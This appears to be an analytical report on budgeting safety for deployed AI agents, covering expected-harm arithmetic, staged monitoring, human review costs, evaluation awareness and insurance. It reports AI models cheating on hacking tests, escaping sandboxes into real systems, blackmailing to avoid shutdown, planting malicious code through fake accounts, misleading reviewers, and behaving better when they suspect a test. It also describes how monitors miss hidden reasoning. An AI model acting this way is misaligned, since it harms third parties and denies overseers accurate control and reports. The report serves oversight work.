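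These rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, but a firm can't put them directly into its harm formula. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones under normal instructions. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Stricter instructions reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test.

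Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 79% as minor or negligible. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent runs they came from, so they can't show whether agents are becoming safer.

### What would cancel a 150-fold increase

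The illustrative firm's expansion raised its expected harm from $10,000 to $1.5 million a day. If a new model cut the firm's rate of serious errors by the same factor as in the sandbox test, the firm would be much safer by that measure, but its expected daily harm would still be higher than before the expansion.

| Expected harm | Before the expansion | After it, same model | After it, 12.6 times fewer errors per action |
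|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $0.05 | $0.25 | $0.02 |
| Per run | $1.00 | $15.00 | $1.19 |
| Per day | $10,000 | $1.5 million | $119,000 |

Each action is now safer than before the expansion, but the firm does about 12 times as much harm a day. If people used to do the same work and their errors did more harm, society gains from the expansion. If the work is new, or if the concern is a catastrophe that must not happen even once, the total matters more than harm per action.

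To bring the daily total back to $10,000 by improving the model alone, the firm would need an error rate 150 times lower, or one serious uncaught error in 150 million actions. At 6 million actions a day, that is one such error every 25 days. The firm could instead combine the 12.6-fold better model with two other changes: disconnecting the agents from the systems where errors cost more, so that an error costs $50,000 again, and adding a check that catches about 58% of the remaining errors.

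Wider autonomy could make the growth in expected harm harder to offset. The firm's original error rate was based on existing checks stopping nine in ten serious errors. If the firm trusted the new model enough to drop those checks, expected harm would be ten times higher, and the model would have to be 1,500 times better to cancel the growth. A 12.6-fold improvement would barely make up for the missing checks and would do almost nothing to offset the higher volume and more damaging errors.

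A better model can offset a smaller expansion. If a firm doubled its volume and gave agents access to systems where errors do three times as much harm, its exposure would increase sixfold, and the same improvement would more than offset that. But a better model does not by itself justify expanding all three parts of exposure at once.

### A higher worst case

The cost of an error depends on the model's ability as well as the tools that the firm provides, because a more capable agent can do more with the same tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better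 protected network in which AISI had not planted a way in.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test network took five months to build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 60 typical runs instead of 23.

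The test has important limits, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In an earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI's result therefore doesn't prove that these models can break into any well-defended company, but it does show that the worst case can change within months, faster than many firms review their agents' permissions.

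More reliable safeguards offset part of the risk from wider autonomy and tool access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But if a successful request to Astra causes more than five times as much damage, the expected harm from the same number of attempts still rises.

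Greater ability can also raise the expected harm from ordinary errors, even if it makes them less frequent. Suppose one in 1,000 of a firm's serious errors leads to the worst outcome the agent can cause, and the rest cost $50,000 each. If the worst outcome costs $10 million, the average error costs about $60,000. With a more capable model whose worst outcome costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.05 million, or 17.5 times as much. Even if the new model makes 12.6 times fewer errors, expected harm rises by about 40%, and 95% of it comes from the one-in-1,000 errors, which the firm may never have seen.

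Permissions limit the worst case only as long as the agent can't get around them. In 2026, agents from several developers got out of their test environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems. TechTarget recounts that in several cases the agent was pursuing its assigned task and exploited an unintended opening. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding such openings and can take more serious actions once outside. A model can therefore widen its own tool access, and a deployer that rates an agent only by the tools it was given will underestimate the risk.

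Such failures are rare per run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is a rate of one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to gain such access. Three of the cases came from about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. Connecting more agents to the internet could therefore make such incidents much more common, even if the models did not change.

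Anthropic raised its risk rating after these incidents. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, and kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2 even though that model did better in the sandbox test.

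## Whether safeguards get cheaper per action as deployment grows

When a better model doesn't offset wider exposure, a firm has to make up the difference with safeguards. Its budget depends heavily on whether they have a fixed cost or a cost per action. In the spending formula, c is the amount of spending that cuts the remaining harm to 37% of its previous level. It stays the same at any volume if the safeguards have a fixed cost, but grows with the number of actions if they have a cost per action.

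The hypothetical firm's expansion increases its actions from 200,000 to 6 million a day and its expected harm before new safeguards from $10,000 to $1.5 million. The table shows the two extremes. The figures are illustrative.

| | Before the expansion | After it, c stays at $2,000 | After it, c grows to $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best spending per day | $3,200 | $13,200 | $193,000 |
| Spending per action | 1.6 cents | 0.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
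| Residual harm per day | $2,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 |

The best budget rises about fourfold in one case and 60-fold in the other. In the second case, volume accounts for a factor of 30, and the other factor of two comes from costlier errors, which justify spending twice as much on each action. If the firm believes that c is still $2,000 when it is really $60,000, and so spends $13,200, about $1.2 million of harm a day remains.

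Most firms can buy both fixed-cost and per-action safeguards, and the fixed-cost ones become better value as deployment grows. For example, a safeguard might cost $10,000 a day at any volume and remove 90% of the harm. Before the expansion, it would cost as much as all the harm it was meant to reduce. Afterwards, in the per-action case, it would let the firm cut its other safety spending from $193,000 to $55,000 a day without increasing residual harm.

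### Monitoring in stages

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers, though the share varies substantially between workloads. If the illustrative firm's agents use 5 cents of computing power per action, monitoring would cost one cent per action, or $2,000 a day before the expansion and $60,000 after it. These amounts equal c in the per-action case, but the match would be exact only if monitoring cut the remaining harm to 37% of its level without monitoring. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how much harm its monitoring prevents.

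The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to a series of AI investigators, each more sophisticated and expensive than the last. The investigators check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff.

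In a hypothetical deployment, each run costs $1 in computing power, and a detector checks it for 2 cents. The detector flags 5% of runs, and an AI investigator examines each of those for $3, which adds an average of 15 cents per run. Staff look into one in 50 of the flagged runs at $30 each, which adds another 3 cents. Monitoring therefore costs 20 cents per run, compared with $3 if the AI investigator examined every run.

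This arrangement makes monitoring cheaper at any given volume, but the cost per run doesn't fall as volume grows, because thirty times as many runs produce thirty times as many flags. Lowering it further requires a detector that raises fewer false alarms. If the detector flagged 1% of runs instead of 5%, the average cost would drop to less than 6 cents. A developer can pay for that improvement once and use it everywhere, and a larger deployment provides more examples for training the detector. Per-action safeguards can therefore get cheaper with scale, but only if someone invests in improving them.

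The drawback is that later stages can't catch dangerous runs that the first stage misses. If the detector flags 80% of dangerous runs, the whole system can catch at most 80%, however good the investigators are.

Monitoring could also become less effective as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a concern at Anthropic that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read their written reasoning would catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity may avoid this problem. But an investigator that can no longer follow an agent's reasoning may have to refer more cases to people,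 whose review is by far the most expensive stage.

### The cost of human review

The next table compares two ways to review an agent's actions. It assumes that a reviewer costs $50 an hour and that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. In the first, the reviewer spends ten seconds approving each action. In the second, the reviewer spends two minutes on each irreversible action and leaves the rest to automated checks.

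| Actions per day | Ten seconds on every action | Two minutes on each irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $2,800 (7 reviewers) | $270 (less than one reviewer) |
| 200,000 | $27,800 (about 70) | $2,700 (7) |
| 6 million | $833,000 (about 2,080) | $80,000 (200) |
| 60 million | $8.3 million (about 20,800) | $800,000 (2,000) |

Requiring approval for every action costs about 14 cents per action at any volume. Before the expansion, the average action carries 5 cents of expected harm, so the firm would be better off accepting the errors. Afterwards, the expected harm is 25 cents per action, and requiring approval would be better than adding no safeguard if reviewers caught at least 56% of the errors.

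Human reviewers probably wouldn't catch every serious error that the existing checks miss, because only one action in a million contains one. A reviewer who approves an action every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and would see such an error about once in 350 working days. Few people could stay alert for that long, as Anthropic's experience with its coding agent suggests. If reviewers caught 30% of the errors, each 14-cent review would prevent less than 8 cents of harm.

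If people review only irreversible actions, each reviewer has 240 decisions a day and more time for each one. The cost of review still grows thirtyfold when volume does. Computing power tends to get cheaper over time but reviewers' time does not, so human review is likely to take up a growing share of the cost of running agents unless firms keep narrowing what people have to check.

### Whether alignment training carries over to new uses

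A safeguard is a fixed cost only if it keeps working when people use the model in new ways. If alignment training costs $10 million and the model then takes 10 billion actions, the training costs a tenth of a cent per action. With ten times as many actions of the same kind, it costs a hundredth of a cent. But if the growth comes from ten new kinds of work, and each needs its own $10 million of training, the cost per action doesn't fall.

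Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 was discouraging at first. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but when researchers gave Claude tools and put it in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

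Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra examples to find training that would carry over. They then tested it in scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training examples | Amount | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
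| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios like the tests. This is surprising because they were ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. The results depended a great deal on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

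Other cheap changes to training also helped. Adding tools to the chat-based safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the task. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, Lindsey was much less hopeful, judging that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' methods carried over from conversations to a few fictional dilemmas and an audit, on models that are now old. That is good evidence that training can carry over, but developers still can't count on it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026)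 shows one reason the results are hard to predict. Two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

Events in the summer of 2026 also support Lindsey's caution. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, but its training had not removed them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

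A firm should therefore expect training to stay cheap per action when it gives an agent more of the same work, and should test the agent again before giving it a new kind of work. The test has to differ from the training, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores without improving the results of separate audits. A firm that estimated expected harm from such scores would cut its safety budget even though its agents were about as dangerous as before.

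### AI that does the safety work

Safety work would become much cheaper if AI systems could do most of it. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that this will let safeguards keep up with the models' abilities.

The best evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to correct ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas, but they never saw the test questions.

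For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents didn't know about. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

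The cost difference is still large enough to matter. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, about the same as six and a half hours of a human researcher's time. The $4 excludes the computing power used to train the small models. In an earlier project where Anthropic included training in the cost, 800 hours of automated research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

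Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training.

Inexpensive training can weaken a model's other abilities. In the main experiment, the small models became worse at following detailed instructions after training for each of the ten problems, and in five cases the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, though a customer might well notice a smaller one.

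A more serious objection is that an AI checker may share the flaws of the AI it checks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent repeated a training run hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count would leave out any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection either, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

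Shared flaws limit how much safety a firm gains by adding more checks. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and a second, independent monitor misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. But if half of the first monitor's misses come from a blind spot that every copy of the model has, two copies would miss 5.5%. A third would lower that to about 5%, and further copies could never bring it below 5%. A monitor from a different model family, which Anderson recommends, or a permission limit that doesn't rely on a model's judgement would add much more safety than another copy.

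Automated research also needs something to measure. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests, and they don't claim that their results extend to research where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a blog post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that funders test how far such work can scale by awarding money in stages. A team would first receive about $5 million to show that a measure of safety improves as the team spends more on computing. If the team succeeded, it would receive about $14 million and later $108 million, as long as more spending kept improving the measure enough. The measure might be the number of distinct, serious flaws that a system finds in a model, with an expert judging their quality.

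The resulting graph would show how much safety each additional dollar buys, which is information the expected-harm rule requires and which is usually missing. One objection is that a team with $100 million at stake will learn to raise the measure without making anything safer. The post accepts that this may happen and suggests that funders stop a project when it does. Funders can do so only if they can tell when the measure is being gamed, so the expert's judgement could become the most expensive part of the project.

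### Why the cost may peak and then fall

Some writers call the extra cost of making a technology safe its safety tax. One argument is that for AI this tax will rise and later fall. Early systems need relatively few precautions against the worst outcomes because they aren't capable enough to cause them. Mature systems may also need few, because by then researchers will have found designs that are safe without constant supervision. The tax is highest in between, when AI is somewhat more capable than people and the methods for controlling it are still new.

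Automation could make the peak higher if it speeds up capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues see this as a risk because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than half an hour. The gap between the two kinds of research should shrink once AI systems become good at judging safety work.

If the argument is right, a developer that projects today's cost of safety forward will set aside too little for the next few years and perhaps too much after that. OpenAI's decision to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools fits the rising part of the curve. The falling part is still a guess, because it assumes that what researchers learn about one generation of models applies to the next, and a new way of building AI could make much of that knowledge obsolete. A company will also benefit from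 the cheaper period only if it gets through the peak without a catastrophe.

### Who pays

Developers pay for most fixed-cost safeguards, including alignment training, pre-release tests and research into better detectors. Deployers pay for many of the recurring ones, such as reviewers and their own monitors. This division mostly makes sense, because a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of actions, while a firm that runs 20,000 actions a day could not afford it.

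Developers also have recurring costs. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the 20% figure reflects internal research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company will not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, but predicts that the cost will reduce margins.

If a developer monitors customers' agents and pays for it itself, customers have no financial reason to avoid work that needs a lot of monitoring. If the developer sells monitoring as an optional extra, the firms that bear the smallest share of the harm their agents cause will be the first to decline it. Making monitoring compulsory and including it in the price of each action avoids both problems, as long as riskier actions cost more. At one cent per action, monitoring would add $60,000 a day to the illustrative firm's bill after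 the expansion.

A firm that runs an open model on its own computers still benefits from the developer's training, but the developer doesn't monitor the model's use, so the firm has to build or buy its own monitoring. For a small firm, this may cost more than it saved by running the model itself.

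## How to set safety effort when failure rates are unknown

To work out what a safeguard is worth, a firm needs to know how often its agents would fail without it. Often the firm's best evidence is a record with no failures. Such a record puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, but that limit is higher than most people expect.

Suppose the illustrative firm, still at its original volume of 200,000 actions a day, has switched to a new model. People spend two minutes checking each irreversible action before the agent takes it, which costs about $2,700 a day. In the first million actions, or five days, the reviewers have stopped no serious errors, and none has got past them. The firm wonders whether it can now stop requiring human approval.

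### What a clean record proves

With an independent error chance of p per action, the chance of n clean actions is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean actions, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most

3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 3/n. If the rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

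After a million actions without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 per million. At 200,000 actions a day, that limit allows up to 0.6 serious errors a day, or $30,000 of harm if each costs $50,000. If the firm expanded to 6 million actions a day and each error cost $250,000, the same limit would allow up to 18 serious errors and $4.5 million of harm a day.

Showing that an agent meets a strict target takes a very long record of error-free work. The expanded firm needs an error rate of one in 150 million to bring its expected harm back to $10,000 a day. Demonstrating that rate takes 450 million actions without an error, which is 75 days of work at the expanded volume and more than six years at the original one. An agent that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would make three errors on average in 450 million actions. For an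 even chance of passing, its error rate would have to be less than a quarter of the target.

Many records also contain less evidence than their length suggests. Suppose the million actions came from 300 kinds of task, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails at any given kind. The firm then has 300 trials instead of a million, and the agent could fail every time on up to 1% of new kinds of task.

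The rule also assumes that somebody notices the errors. If the firm noticed only half of them, a million actions with no noticed errors would put the limit at 6 per million. For example, Anthropic's first scan found only three of the four cases in which Claude broke into real systems, because the automated search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August 2026 while gathering material for METR.

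### What the firm believed beforehand

The rule of three does not use anything the firm knew before the new model started work. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge, written as probabilities called a prior, with the model's record. Suppose the firm considers three error rates possible, based on experience with similar models.

| Serious errors per million actions, without approval | Probability beforehand | Chance of a clean million | Probability afterwards |
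|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 15% | 37% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% | 2% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of all three products. The average rate falls from 0.96 to 0.24 errors per million. Without approval, the firm should now expect about 0.05 serious errors a day. This is a best estimate, and it is far below the rule of three's cautious limit of 0.6.

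The best estimate depends heavily on the prior. A more pessimistic firm that started with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% would estimate an average of 0.64 errors per million after the same clean record.

A model update weakens the record, because the evidence comes from a model that the firm no longer uses. Suppose an update has a one-in-five chance of changing the agent so much that the old record is irrelevant. The firm's estimate is then 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.38 errors per million. This is 60% higher than before the update, although the agent hasn't made any errors.

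Developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Tests that the model recognises

A firm could quickly lengthen its record by testing agents, but the results will mislead it if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

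This doesn't mean that the model was sure of it or behaved better as a result. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it may have the same thought during real work. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are not.

The 96% does mean that the test had very few cases in which the model didn't raise the possibility. If a test with that percentage had 1,000 cases and the model behaved well in all of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. But the model would have voiced no suspicion in only about 40 of those cases, and the upper bound for those alone would be 7.5%.

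The evidence is mixed on how much suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on both sides. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open reasoning models behaved much the same on benchmarks whether or not their written reasoning mentioned a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse harmful requests more often. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), by contrast, making models more aware of a test led them to carry out harmful tasks more often when the tasks were hypothetical.

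In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 broke a rule far less often when told it was being tested. On a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a small experiment, done in a couple of days on a single task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. But if the illustrative firm's million clean actions had come from a recognisable test, and the same fivefold gap applied, the upper limit on the error rate in real work would be about 15 per million actions, or three errors a day.

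Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A deployer needs that information to correct the test results.

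Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to people unconnected with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code. UK AISI concluded that the model had not acted correctly on evidence that the harm would be real, and recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test.

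Researchers are working on tests that stay valid even when a model recognizes them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe an AISI method in which the model acts as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Evaluators check whether it sabotages safety research and separately measure how well it can tell tests from real use. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in a particular style only during tests, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did in deployment. However, they had trained in a harmless habit, and one that a model developed by itself may be harder to suppress. Until such methods mature, a firm should give more weight to a clean record from supervised real work than to an equally long one from tests.

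### Four ways to decide about human approval

The illustrative firm's record does come from real work. Approval costs $2,700 a day and, as assumed earlier for human review, stops nine in ten serious errors. It pays for itself if the agent would otherwise make more than about 0.3 serious errors per million actions. Under the rule of three, the true rate could be up to ten times that, so the record doesn't show whether approval is worth its cost.

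| Serious errors per million actions | Probability | Daily cost with approval | Daily cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | $2,800 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 9% | $3,700 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 2% | $5,700 | $30,000 |

**Expected value.** The average cost, weighted by these probabilities, is $2,900 a day with approval and $2,400 without it, so the firm should remove approval and save about $500 a day. The margin is small, however, and the pessimistic firm, which estimates 0.64 errors per million, should keep approval. So should a firm that has just had the model update described above.

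**Minimax regret.** Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost given the true error rate. Under the minimax rule, the firm picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, without using probabilities. Keeping approval has a maximum regret of $1,800 a day, at the lowest error rate, and removing it has a maximum of $24,300 a day, at the highest. The firm should therefore keep approval until it can rule out rates above about 0.5 per million, which by the rule of three takes about 6 million error-free actions, or a month of work. However, the result depends on which rates the firm considers possible, because a very unlikely rate counts as much as a likely one.

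The firm could also run a further trial, keeping approval for another five days before deciding. A serious error has a 16% chance of coming up in that time. If one does, the estimated rate rises to about 0.77 per million, and keeping approval then saves about $4,200 a day compared with removing it. The trial costs about $2,500, because the firm forgoes the expected saving of $500 a day from removing approval. If the firm plans to use the model for 100 days, running the trial is on average $62,000 better than removing approval now and never reconsidering.

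The firm could get the same information for $2,500 less by removing approval now and restoring it after the first serious error. This works only if the firm would notice the error promptly without reviewers and can afford the damage.

**Gross disproportion.** British safety law requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, a standard known as ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The law sets no single figure for gross disproportion, though the British safety regulator has mentioned factors from about 2 to 10 in its guidance. Approval costs the firm $2,700 a day and prevents about $2,200 of expected harm. The ratio is 1.2, which is below that range, so the firm should keep approval. With a factor of 2, another million clean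 actions would justify removing it. With a factor of 3, no clean record would be enough, because even at the lowest of the three rates, approval costs slightly less than three times the harm it prevents.

| Method | Decision now | When the firm could remove approval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Remove | Now |
| Further trial | Keep for five days | After another clean million actions |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | Keep | After another clean million actions |
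| Minimax regret | Keep | After about 5 million more clean actions |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | Keep | Never, if these are the only possible rates |

For mistaken payments that the firm itself would bear, a further trial is sensible because it costs less than one day of approval. If the errors could injure people, which is the kind of risk ALARP was designed for, gross disproportion is a better test than expected value. Expected value would let the firm trade other people's safety for a small saving of its own.

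The methods disagree only because the decision is close. After the firm's expansion, requiring approval for irreversible actions costs $80,000 a day, but errors are so much more frequent and expensive that approval pays for itself above 0.06 errors per million. All three rates in the table are higher, so the firm should keep approval under all four methods, and a trial has no value because it couldn't change the decision.

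### Fixing a safety share in advance

Gan applies minimax regret to a much larger decision, the constant share of computing power that an AI developer should devote to safety research. A regulator must set the share without knowing which of 13 versions of the world is true. The versions differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models. With the same limit on lost service as in Gan's main case, the rule with the smallest maximum regret devotes 14.5% of computing power to safety research.

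In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, committing in advance raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, by at most 0.15 percentage points over the best constant share for a regulator who knew the truth. This maximum rises to 0.28 points with higher limits on lost service, and to 1.13 points with changes to the model's other assumptions. The difference is small because the limit on lost service determines how much safety work the regulator can require, and the loss is the same whether safety research works well or badly. Requiring as much safety work as the limit allows is therefore close to the best choice either way.

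In the other three versions, safety compute also advances capability, a fifth as effectively as compute meant for that purpose. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less service, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety research. The fixed rule's regret rises to as much as 5.9 points. Finding out beforehand whether this spillover exists would eliminate that regret, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Gan's exercise assumes the answer would be free and certain, but it is still a good reason to study how much safety work advances capabilities before fixing a share by law.

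The fixed rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan's baseline assumes, the chance of catastrophe under the rule is 97%, and no other constant share that keeps the loss of service acceptable would do better. The exercise also takes the acceptable loss of service as given. It supports committing to a share once society has decided how much to give up for safety, but it doesn't help with that decision, which Jones's estimates left very uncertain.

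### Prices from insurers

Insurance could spare the firm much of this estimation. An insurer loses money if it sets the price too low, so it has a reason to estimate the risk carefully. If it charged the illustrative firm $3,000 a day less for keeping human approval, the discount would exceed the $2,700 cost, and the firm could decide without knowing the error rate.

In 2026, however, many insurers were moving away from covering AI risk. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from any trained system that can create content, including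 text and code. Most agents probably fit that definition.

By November, such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought separate AI policies. She thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, though she also runs a company that aims to help them price it. Other policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warns that a broad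 exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup that wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions, and back the remaining risk with its own money. This could produce the data insurers need, since the same company would see both the actions and the losses. For now, as Lyons points out, insurers have little loss history to work from, and a single AI fault can cause thousands of identical claims at once.

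Claims that arrive together are a problem even for an insurer that knows the average loss exactly. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, so the average loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If all the firms use the same model and a flaw hits them together, the insurer will face $1 billion of claims in one year out of 100 and none in the rest. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve and has to charge its clients for holding it.

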